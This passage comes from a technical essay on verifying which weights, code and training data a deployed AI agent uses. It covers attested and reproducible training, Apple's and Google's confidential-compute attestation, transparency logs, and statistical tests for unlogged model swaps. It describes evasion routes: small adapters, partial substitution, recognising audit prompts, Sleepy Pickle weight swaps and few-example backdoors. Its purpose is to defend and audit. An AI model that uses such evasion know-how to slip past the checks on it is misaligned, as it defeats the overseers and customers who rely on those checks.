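This work also helps with training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-weight model, with bit-for-bit agreement between the program that generates answers and the program that trains on them. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) aims for the same agreement when the two programs divide their work differently.

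Repeatable training has become common in industry, according to *DASH* (2026), mainly because engineers need it to diagnose failures. *DASH* reports that a repeatable version of attention, one of the main calculations in a language model, lowers throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method makes the slower half of that calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. Repeatable training also depends on the order of the training data. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes software that keeps each batch the same when the number of GPUs changes.

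### A training run that anyone can check

Most of this work lets a developer repeat its own training. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wanted outsiders to be able to repeat a model's training on their own computers. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They published all the training data, the code, a digest for every training step and a weight checkpoint for every hundredth step.

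To get the same bits on different processors, they fixed the order of every sum and rounded after each multiplication. They treated extremely small numbers as zero on every processor, because Apple's GPUs do so. They computed each random number from a seed and its position in the sequence, so it was the same whichever GPU needed it. The order of the data also didn't depend on the number of GPUs.

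An auditor can start from a published checkpoint, replay a step on a single machine and compare the digests. A mismatch would expose training text that the developer hadn't declared. Checking the whole run takes many auditors, because one GPU would need over two years to replay it, at about 15 minutes per step. These estimates are based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a server with eight GPUs.

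Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and nearly seven times slower when a digest was computed after every step. Donaghy and colleagues expect that computing digests on the GPUs will remove most of the extra time they add. Partly because of the slowdown, the team trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests. Auditors also rely on Gensyn's own arithmetic library, which Gensyn describes as proprietary.

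### Learning from private conversations

Anyone can check Open-1B because all its training data is public. An agent's operator may want to train on its customers' conversations instead, as Cursor does with its users' interactions. Suppose agent A's operator does this in June:

```
W8 = train(W6, training code, conversations, random seed)
```

Even if this calculation always gives W8, the public can't repeat it without the conversations. Publishing them with the names removed wouldn't help, because training on slightly different text would produce different weights and a different digest. The operator could commit itself to the conversations by logging their digest, but the public still couldn't repeat the training from the digest alone.

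The operator could prove to a customer that the training data included her conversations by gathering salted digests of all the conversations in a Merkle tree, as with her memory notes. She still couldn't tell whether somebody had added a thousand fake conversations to the data.

If the customers agreed, an auditor bound to secrecy could receive the conversations and repeat the training. The auditor would have to do this before any customer asked the operator to delete their data, because after a deletion even the operator could not recreate W8 from the log.

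### Attested and proven training

Two substitutes let the operator keep the conversations private. One is attested training, in which hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which data and what weights came out. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early prototype that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most servers already have. The chip records digests of the server's basic software at startup, then ties digests of the training code and data to the digest of the finished weights.

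The auditor needs a reproducible build of the training program to know what the program behind the signed digest does. The training itself doesn't have to be repeatable, since nobody repeats it. The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the system around the chip. The prototype was far from ready for agent A. It could only train an existing model further, it required publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it.

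A cryptographic proof of training relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The operator publishes the training code and digests of W6, the conversations and W8. It then computes a proof that running this code on inputs matching the published digests produces W8. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the conversations secret. The proof must cover every multiplication and rounding in the training, so producing it takes far more computation than the training itself. If it took a thousand times as much, the proof for a one-hour update would occupy the same computers for about six weeks.

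Some checks use less computation because they look for signs of honest training instead of proving every step. Donaghy and colleagues warn that these checks give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor, which an attacker can insert with a few training examples.

| Method | Who sees the conversations | Whom or what outsiders must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replay | Everyone | At least one honest auditor for each step | Training about five times slower for Open-1B, plus the auditors' computing |
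| Private replay | The auditor | The auditor | Similar, with one auditor doing all the checking |
| Attested training | Only the operator | The hardware and the approved software | Probably small: signing records added less than 8% in Intel's Atlas prototype |
| Cryptographic proof | Only the operator | The proof method and the program that checks it | Far more computing than the training |

For an operator that updates its agent often, attestation is the more practical of the two substitutes. Atlas's 8% figure is only a rough guide to the overhead of attestation, because it comes from small models.

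Neither the attestation nor the proof shows that the training data was harmless. Both would still be valid if an attacker had spent June feeding agent A conversations in which it skips the purchase confirmation.

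## Proving that the running agent matches the log

An auditor who rebuilds agent A's wrapper program can confirm that T5 came from the published source code, but he can't tell whether any server is running it. To show what is running, a chip in the server can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software and files the machine has loaded. The customer's phone can compare the attestation with the log before sending the agent anything.

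### From the chip to the phone

The chip maker puts a private key in each chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. While the server starts up, the chip keeps a digest of everything loaded so far, called the measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as typically a hash chain. For agent A, a simplified chain might be:

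```
m0 = 32 zero bytes
m1 = H(m0 ‖ digest of the operating system)
m2 = H(m1 ‖ T5)
m3 = H(m2 ‖ W3)
```

Each program hashes the next file before using it. Software can extend the chain but can't set it to a chosen value, so an operator that loads X3 instead of W3 can't produce m3. A dishonest wrapper program could hash W3 and then load X3, but its own digest would differ from T5, so m2 would be wrong.

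The measured software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Otherwise, an administrator could wait for the measurement and then alter the software. When the customer opens a conversation, four things happen:

1. Her phone sends a random number, so that the operator can't answer with an old attestation.
2. The isolated software creates a new pair of keys, and the chip signs the measurement, the random number and the new public key together.
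3. The phone checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate, then recomputes m3 from the digests in the log.
4. If the values match, the phone encrypts her request with the new public key. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The attestation has to include the public key, as Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Otherwise, a server could present a genuine attestation but have the phone encrypt the request for a different machine. Builders can start from existing standards. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites RFC 9334, which sets out an architecture for attestation, and RFC 9711, which defines a format.

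If every customer's phone refuses unlogged software, as in step 4, an operator that skips the log gets no requests.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple relies on this kind of refusal for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 announcement, describes servers, called nodes, that run only code from a list signed by Apple. A separate security processor loads the list, and nobody can change the list while the node is running. Administrators have no remote shell, the usual tool for typing commands on a distant server.

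Apple promised a public append-only log of the measurements of all code on the nodes. Before sending a request, the user's device checks each node's attestation, then encrypts the request key only for nodes whose measurements match a release in the log.

Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates come out, if that is sooner. A device can therefore accept a release that no outsider has been able to examine. The log entry prevents Apple from publishing a cleaned-up version later. But if agent A's operator copied this rule, a harmful release could run for almost three months before any outsider could examine it.

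Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading releases and running them on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who runs unattested code on a node.

The refusal also depends on the device's software, which Apple writes too. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered that software and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They could not match Apple's programs to their source code, because Apple has released only part of the source and doesn't offer reproducible builds.

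Dittmar and colleagues also found a difference between the source and the live service. The published code checks the signature on one of the access tokens that a device sends, but the service still answered when they overwrote that signature with zeros. They concluded that the check exists but seems to be switched off. The flaw doesn't let an attacker in, since a request still needs a second, valid token. But an agent's log should cover settings as well as code, because an auditor who had read only the source would have believed the check was running.

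### Software that passes and misbehaves

Attestation identifies a program but does not show what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* by simulating Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. In this system, Private Cloud Compute has to decrypt the raw picture to turn it into an ordinary image file.

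Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs and recorded the digests of both in a test log. One processed photographs and kept nothing. The other returned the same files but secretly kept a gradient, the list of adjustments that training on the picture would make to part of a model. Both programs passed every check on the 27 test photographs. Husain and Nguyen could use about 48 kilobytes of retained data to reconstruct, almost perfectly, the 64 × 64 pixel version of a picture that the program had used. The reconstruction worked because, in the kind of layer they used, the gradient contains copies of the input multiplied by different numbers.

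The test ran on ordinary computers with a software key in place of a chip, and it is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. It does show that the client accepted any program with a valid attestation and a log entry. Mortensen's sample code also requires the digest to be on a list of programs that someone has reviewed. Agent A's customers could adopt that rule, but the operator would then have to give reviewers each release before using it, instead of up to 90 days later.

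### Routing that can't single out a customer

Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who controls one node from steering a particular person's requests to it, a protection it calls target diffusion. Each request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. A single-use token shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, then offers the device a small group of nodes. The load balancer can't identify the user, so it can't direct a chosen victim to a compromised node. Outsiders can also test statistically whether it selects nodes fairly.

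This would defend well against an operator that wanted to give one customer the altered weights X3, because the operator wouldn't know which request was hers. But it works less well once a node has decrypted the request, since the text may identify her. Dittmar and colleagues found that the node also receives enough information about the tokens to tell which requests belong together.

Agent A's user can hardly stay anonymous. The agent reads her mail and loads its memory, so whichever server runs it has data that identifies her. Her phone could store the memory and send it with each request, which would let the operator choose servers without knowing her name, but then the agent couldn't work while the phone was off.

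### Whether the log covers model weights

Apple's promise to log measurements applies to "all code". The 2024 announcement mentions weights only indirectly, stating that "all code and model assets" have the same protection as the Signed System Volume, the part of macOS that holds the system's files. The computer checks those files against a signed digest. Such a check would stop a node from using a damaged or altered model file, but the public would not learn from it that Apple had approved a new model unless the model's digest also went into the log.

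Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a major revision of Apple's security guide to 7 July and reproduces the new table of contents, which lists "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a node behaves between restarts. This suggests Apple can change some things on a node without new code. Dittmar and colleagues found that each request identifies its model and adapter by name, but a name can stay the same when the file changes. Researchers can't check the production weights either, because Apple's tools let them run the software only with demonstration models.

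Private Cloud Compute is therefore strong evidence that a company can log and attest its code at scale. But it isn't known to log and attest every weight change, which agent A's log requires. The chain at the start of this section would cover weight changes by including W3 in the measurement.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run its most demanding AI requests, including those where a model uses tools, on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system built on NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with an isolation feature called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices reject anything else. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the two companies built open-source software for the machines that host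 the isolated programs, so outsiders can inspect that layer too.

Apple made two additions that would suit an agent's log. The first is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, separate from the software log. If devices accept only listed machines, an attacker can't add an unlisted server with a compromised chip. The second is a rule for components that someone could use to steal user data. Their attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust (the chips or keys on which all the other signatures depend) from independent vendors, so that a key stolen from one vendor isn't enough to forge the attestation.

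Husain and Nguyen point out that the arrangement also requires users to trust the chips, firmware and supply chains of more companies. It was incomplete at launch, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs a similar service for Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes the digest of each server program in a ledger before the program handles any requests. Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. Their public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), says the system protects well against a rogue employee but not against Google itself.

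The weakness of the Google design that Anderson and colleagues reviewed is that Google checks the attestation itself. The phone trusts a fixed public key, whereas Apple's devices compare each node's measurements with a public log. Google's internal key store uses the matching private key only for a server that has an authorisation token, which a central Google system called Borg Prime issues after checking the server's attestation. If Google as a whole decided to cheat, it could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server. Anderson and colleagues consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because Google also designs the chips that run the models.

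They found several gaps in the transparency log:

- Only Google, and auditors to whom it gave internal access, could check whether the system's components were compromised.
- It was unclear whether the log covered configuration packages that might contain security settings.
- The instructions for auditors did not explain how to recognise a genuine signing key, so the check would have passed with anyone's key.
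- The example in those instructions skipped the check that an entry was in Sigstore's log.

A smaller flaw was in Google's method for computing the digest that identifies a group of signing keys. The method joined three pieces of text with spaces before hashing them, so "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gave the same digest as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". The reviewers thought the impact was minimal, but an agent's log should avoid the problem by giving every field a fixed length.

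In November 2025, Google said future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestations and confirm that they contained only approved programs. Until then, customers can use the ledger to hold Google accountable for the digests it publishes, but not to check which programs its servers run.

### What a persistent agent needs

Apple's nodes are easier to attest than agent A because they change less. They delete a user's data after answering and can't load new code until they restart. Agent A keeps its memory for months and can gain an adapter, a tool or a permission halfway through a task. Apple's service has moved a little in this direction. The July contents page of its security guide lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps limited information between requests during one connection.

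The operator could extend the measurement with every change, but after the first new memory note the result would match no value in the public log. A more practical design is to measure a small, fixed program at startup and let it control everything that changes. This program, here called the gatekeeper, has to be out of the agent's reach. It would apply a different rule to each kind of change:

| Change | What the gatekeeper does first |
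|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | Hashes the file as it loads and checks an inclusion proof for that digest |
| Permission | Checks that the new state is in the log with the required signatures |
| Tool | Compares the tool's description, and its program if available, with the logged digests |
| Memory | Checks that it has the latest version, and commits each new version to the map |

The gatekeeper then signs each answer together with a digest of the agent's state at that moment:

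```
state = H(W3 ‖ L1 ‖ T5 ‖ permissions digest ‖ K1)
```

L1 is the adapter, and K1 is the salted commitment to the customer's memory. Her phone can look up these values, recompute the digest and compare. The check depends on the gatekeeper reporting the state correctly, but the gatekeeper never changes between releases, so auditors have time to examine it.

Researchers have designed some of these parts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that links each output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt. The system hashes the base weights and adapter once, at startup, and reuses that digest for every answer. This works only while neither changes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, which measures agents, base models, adapters and tools before any of them can influence what happens. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026)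 describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which combines the digests of several components into one attested identity.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before each run, and blocks the run if anything differs. But when the agent passes a request to a second agent in another office or company, nobody checks the second one. The first agent's gatekeeper should require an attestation from every sub-agent before sharing a permission or a memory note with it.

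### Restarts and old memories

The gatekeeper loses all its data when its server restarts, so the operator has to store the agent's state on disk. Encryption and signatures can prevent the operator from reading or altering the stored copy, but not from supplying an old one. An old copy could explain the customer's 10:17 payment on 14 March, two minutes after the permission expired. If somebody restarted agent A with a copy from 10:10, the gatekeeper would load a valid state that still allowed payments.

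To prevent this, the gatekeeper must fetch the current value from the verifiable map before it acts, along with a recent tree head signed by enough witnesses. It also needs a clock that the operator can't set, or it could accept yesterday's tree head as today's.

The customer's phone can't refuse an altered agent while the phone is inactive. Agent A might sort her mail or pay a bill at 3 a.m., using access it already has, so the services it uses would have to make the same check. If the mail provider and payment service required a fresh attestation before accepting agent A's token, an unlogged version could still run, but it couldn't read her mail or spend her money. This would not protect anything already in the agent's memory.

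### Changes made after the measurement

A measurement describes what a machine loaded, but an attacker may be able to change the running program afterwards. If a malicious request takes control of the wrapper program through a flaw, the chip will keep signing m3. Apple reduces this risk by blocking new code and regularly replacing the memory areas that handle user data. An agent that writes and runs its own code can't work under that ban, so the gatekeeper should keep the agent's code in a separate area with no access to the weights or the signing key.

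Loading the weights is another weak point. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions Sleepy Pickle, an attack by the security firm's researchers that swaps a model's weights as software loads them. It exploits pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data, so the file's digest could match the log while the server ended up with different weights in memory. The operator should use a format that holds only numbers, and the gatekeeper should hash the weights in memory after loading.

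The measurement can also leave something out from the start. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, reports that Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and found eight serious ways to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. An auditor should therefore try to change agent A's behaviour without changing m3, for example through startup settings, before customers rely on the comparison.

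### Who holds the chips

Attestation depends on a secret inside a chip that the operator usually keeps in its own building. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on the attestation hardware in servers. An operator that extracted a chip's signing key could sign m3 for a machine running X3, and the customer's phone would accept the result. The chip maker could cancel that chip's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

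Apple already assumed in its 2024 announcement that a skilled attacker might have physical access to a node. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Target diffusion limits what an attacker gains from one compromised machine. Google says it also hardened its nodes against physical theft of data. These measures should make an attack by an outsider or a few employees difficult, but they give less protection against the company that carries them out.

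The chip maker can produce a false certificate without a physical attack, because it issues the certificates. Mortensen notes that users of Private Cloud Compute still have to trust Apple to generate the nodes' keys properly and to control its supply chain. Apple designs the chips, runs the log and writes the software on both ends. Most agent operators buy their processors from another company, such as Intel or NVIDIA, and would need that supplier's help to get a false certificate.

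The operator could go further and rent its servers from an independent cloud company, as Apple now does with Google for some requests. The operator would still control the software but would have no physical access to the chips, and the cloud company could not approve software. To pass off X3 as W3 by a physical attack, the operator would then need the cloud company's help or a way into its data centre.

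## Detecting changes that were never logged

According to its log, agent A has run weights W8 since 1 July. At noon on 14 July the operator loads other weights, X8, without logging the change, and at noon on 17 July it switches back to W8. The log is identical to that of an operator that changed nothing. All the proofs pass and the witnesses keep signing, because nobody has altered an entry. Fina could have kept its certificates for 1.1.1.1 out of the logs just as easily.

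A phone that refuses unlogged software would protect its owner from unlogged changes to an agent, but only if hardware attests to what the agent runs. Everyone else has to detect these changes by looking for missing records, false statements or odd behaviour.

### Numbering the records

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an internet draft, tries to make omissions visible by numbering records. It requires one signed record for every important action an agent takes, such as a payment or a configuration change. Each record contains the digest of the previous record and a number one higher than that record's, so a gap in the numbers fails the check. The company that keeps the log must be independent of the operator and must reject any record that breaks the sequence.

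If the operator signs record 43 but withholds it and submits record 44, the log's keeper will refuse record 44 because record 43 is missing. But the operator holds the signing key, so it can sign the later record again as number 43, and nobody will notice unless someone else already has the original record 43. Numbering works better against an intruder who can delete records but can't sign new ones.

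An action that the operator's software never recorded doesn't use up a number, so it leaves no gap. Suppression leaves a gap only if it happens after the software has assigned the number, which limits Emirdag's argument that a gap would reveal suppression even if someone had taken over the recording software. Emirdag also concedes that an operator and a log keeper who collude can suppress anything.

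Numbering also can't reveal records missing from the end of the sequence. If the operator stops submitting after record 42, the first 42 records have no gap. Engineers call this tail truncation, and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) names it as one of the problems that registering an agent's records in a SCITT log should address.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, uses pairs of records instead of numbers. The draft is about AI systems that refuse to generate harmful content. The system must log each request before it decides whether to refuse, and later log exactly one outcome. An auditor can then check that the totals agree, as in the draft's example:

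```
145,000 requests = 140,000 generated + 4,500 refused + 500 errors
```

An operator of agent A could log updates in this way, with one entry before it copies new weights to its servers and another when it finishes. An announced update with no outcome would then stand out. But Kamimura states that the method can't prove "that no unlogged generation occurred", because a request that never enters the log is missing from both sides of the equation. The August revision, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026), states the same limitation. For permissions, an outside service such as the mail provider may have its own records to compare with the log, but no outside service sees which weights the operator loads.

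### Turning silence into a false statement

The operator could also promise to log a signed statement of the agent's current state every hour, whether or not anything has changed:

```
Statement 325, 14 July, 13:00
From 12:00 to 13:00, agent A ran for all customers with
    weights W8, no adapter, template T5
and with nothing else.
Next statement due at 14:00.
```

The statement covers the whole hour because a statement about 13:00 alone would still be true if the operator had switched back to W8 at 12:59. It also gives the time the next statement is due, so readers can tell if that statement is missing, which solves tail truncation.

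The operator could still run X8 in secret, but to hide it for three days, it would have to sign 72 false statements. An operator that only failed to log a change can say that an engineer forgot, or that the change seemed too small to matter. Those excuses are much weaker once the operator has repeatedly signed statements that nothing else was running. Later evidence could contradict each statement, just as it could contradict the start time in a weights entry.

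An honest operator benefits too, provided that a program writes the statements from digests of the files the servers have loaded. If the program copied the digests from last week's log entry instead, it would sign a false statement whenever the files had changed since then. In July 2025, old instructions came back into use at xAI and stayed active for 16 hours. An hourly comparison between the prompt in use and the published one could have alerted staff within the first hour.

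Emirdag's draft similarly requires each record of an action to include the agent's version, but the version is only a text label. A digest of the agent's state, like the one the gatekeeper signs with each answer, would commit the operator to particular weights.

### Comparing answers before and after

An auditor without access to the servers can still send an agent the same prompts in June and July and compare the answers. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, because most agents generate text partly at random. The auditor has to test whether chance could explain the differences between the two sets of answers.

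Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

```
MMD =   average match among the old answers
      + average match among the new answers
      − 2 × average match between old and new answers
```

Suppose the auditor asks the agent to name a colour, four times in each month. In June it answers red, red, red, blue, and in July red, blue, blue, blue. Three of the six possible pairs match within each month, and 6 of the 16 pairs match across the two months:

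```
MMD = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25
```

To judge this number, the auditor uses a permutation test, which divides all eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way and computes the MMD for each division. Of the 70 divisions, 34 give an MMD of at least 0.25, so the result is no evidence of a change. If he had collected 40 answers a month in the same proportions, fewer than one division in 60,000 would give an MMD that large.

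Real answers are longer, so Gao and colleagues measured how closely two answers matched by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. Their simulations used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each side. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models.

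If a lasting change had a 77.4% chance of detection each time, three independent tests would all miss it about 1% of the time. But an auditor who ran the test daily would also get about 18 false alarms a year from an agent that never changed. To reduce these, the auditor would need a stricter threshold, and therefore more answers from the agent for each test.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each set of prompts cost at most $1 to run. The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code by examining its answers about Wikipedia passages, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the operator changed.

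### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Later researchers reduced the cost enough to test continuously. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, and some services will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they averaged each token's value over ten requests per side. Their statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages, which they judged with a permutation test:

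```
S = average over all tokens of | old average − new average |
```

They made 290 altered versions of five small models and scored each test by how reliably it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one. Their test scored 0.915 and the 2024 test scored 0.670, where guessing would score 0.5. Their test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimated that testing one service hourly for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

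All the tests were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA adapters. In one small model, a single step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. An operator that wanted to change agent A unnoticed would therefore have a better chance with a small adapter.

Chauvin and colleagues also watched 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They had no way to confirm these changes, and the test can't distinguish new weights from new server software. It also works only if the operator returns log probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did.

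A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model answers most prompts with the same token every time, but on these "border inputs" it switches between two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, which changes the answers the model gives.

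The auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two tokens are exactly tied, three tries will produce both of them 75% of the time. The auditor later sends the same prompt ten times. Getting the same token every time suggests the tie has gone, since an exact tie would produce that result only once in 512 trials. In most of the commercial services tested, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-based tests, and its accuracy is close to that of tests that use log probabilities.

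An auditor can detect some model substitutions without statistical analysis of the answers. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) compares the token counts that a service reports for fixed prompts with reference counts. In one simulation, the counts matched exactly until the researchers replaced GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, when the reported count rose by 71 to 73 tokens. The count changed because the two models divide text into tokens differently, so this method would not detect new weights that use the old tokenizer.

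### When only some answers change

An operator can also send just a fraction of requests to different weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists likely substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family and a fine-tuned variant. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites evidence that providers can escape detection by substituting at random. Its test checks how the service's answers rank among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

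*API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as an unusual randomness setting, then counts the remaining outliers. It compares this count with the highest count expected from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 services believed to be honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents.

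These are its detection rates when a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B used another model for some of its ordinary-length answers:

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
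| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In a separate comparison with short answers, the 2024 test and the rank test never detected a 10% substitution after the researchers set them to tolerate the same legitimate configurations.

The last row matters most for an agent's log because an unlogged update typically replaces a model with a closely related one, which is the hardest substitution to detect. This test also requires a copy of the claimed weights, so only someone with access to W8 could run it on agent A.

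*DiFR* (2025) notes that the 2024 test and the rank test check only whether a service's answers are statistically consistent with a model. Because they don't fix the random seed, they can't check one answer by repeating it, so even a clear result doesn't identify the weights behind a particular answer.

### Why a persistent agent is harder to test

Most of these tests assume that the same prompt gets the same distribution of answers unless someone changes the model. Agent A's answers also depend on its memory. It will answer a shopping question differently after the customer says she likes fast checkout, and a test can't distinguish this from a change in weights. The test prompts may also end up in the agent's memory, so the first hundred could affect the answers to the next hundred.

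An auditor could use a fresh account with an empty memory for every test. This would keep the answers comparable, but it would miss altered weights that the operator gave to only one customer. To catch those, the auditor would have to test that customer's account, where the memory changes every week, so a difference in the answers might come from the memory rather than the weights.

The nearest evidence on how much this matters comes from changes to the system prompt, which also alter answers without altering weights. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five small models three different system prompts without changing their weights. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test did so in 8. For three of the models, the 2024 test made this error even when the system prompt was a single space. Pages of personal notes could well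 have a larger effect.

Wang and colleagues propose watching which tools an agent chooses instead of what it writes. Their test gives the agent a task and several equivalent tools, such as a meeting to schedule and three calendars. Models have stable preferences among such tools. With 20 situations and 50 requests for each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models, at an estimated cost of well under $1 per service. It gave one false alarm in the 15 cases with altered system prompts.

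This robustness is partly a drawback for an agent's log, because the operator should also log changes to the system prompt. A test that ignores most prompt edits might well have missed the ones to Grok. An auditor could run both kinds of test. If the wording of the answers changed but the choice of tools did not, the auditor would first check the instructions or the memory. If both changed, new weights would be more likely, although a long system prompt can affect both.

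Frequent updates also make testing harder, because each test compares new answers with a baseline, and a logged update makes the old baseline useless. If agent A's operator shipped new weights every five hours, as Cursor has done, the auditor would have to build almost five baselines a day. At up to 1,500 requests per baseline, the search for border inputs alone could take more than 7,000 requests a day. Unless the auditor has the weights, he also has to take each baseline from the running agent. If the operator logged W9 but loaded X9 from the start, the baseline and the later tests would both come from X9, so the tests would not detect the substitution.

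The log makes the tests easier to interpret. A sudden shift in the answers on 14 July is suspicious because the operator logged no update that day. The same shift on 1 July, when the operator logged W8, would be expected, but it could also hide a second, unlogged change made at the same time.

The operator may try to recognise the tests and answer them with the logged weights. A user who sends "x" every hour is easy to spot. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools, and it passed in situations it had been trained on but failed in new ones. They recommend private test questions that the auditor changes regularly. The operator can also use an unlogged model for only some of the requests. When GPT-4o handled half the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini handled the rest, their test no longer detected the substitution.

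None of these tests would show that agent A had gained permission to delete mail, unless a prompt happened to make it do so.

### Legal duties as a deterrent

A failed test gives an auditor reason to suspect an unlogged change, but the auditor can't make the operator explain. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. A regulator with a right to see the operator's records could check them for the change, and an operator that expects such a request has a reason not to hide changes.

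Designers of agent logs often cite Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the automatic recording of events in high-risk AI systems, but they disagree about what it requires. Hood writes that it requires "cryptographically verifiable provenance", while Emirdag summarises it as "tamper-resistant logging". Kamimura's January draft describes a duty to record events automatically and keep the records for at least six months, and presents tamper evidence as the draft's own contribution. Hood probably overstates the duty, since he quotes nothing from the Act to support the stronger reading and neither of the other two mentions a cryptographic requirement. If the Act requires only automatic recording, an operator could comply by keeping a private log that it can edit.

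The duty may not apply to agent A. Emirdag gives credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as examples of high-risk uses, and an assistant that handles mail and train tickets is very different from those. The starting date is also uncertain. Kamimura gave it as 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed postponing it in November 2025.

Older rules may matter more for some agents. Emirdag points out that American brokers must already keep business records for three or six years, depending on the type. If an agent places trades for a broker, investigators can ask for the records of those trades. But those records don't necessarily show which weights the agent was using when it made them.

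Regular statements would make any of these duties easier to enforce. Even without a new law, a customer's contract could require the hourly statements and set a penalty for a false one. The customer would then have to prove only that a statement was false, not that the operator had a duty to report that particular change.

The threat of a penalty works best against changes that last. If each weekly test had a 10% chance of exposing X8, the operator would have an 88% chance of being caught within 20 weeks, but it could run X8 for one afternoon at little risk. The penalty would not deter an outside attacker, who has no contract to lose. An employee who saw X8 being loaded on 14 July could detect even a brief change by comparing that memory with the company's 72 signed public statements.

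## The cost of logging frequent updates

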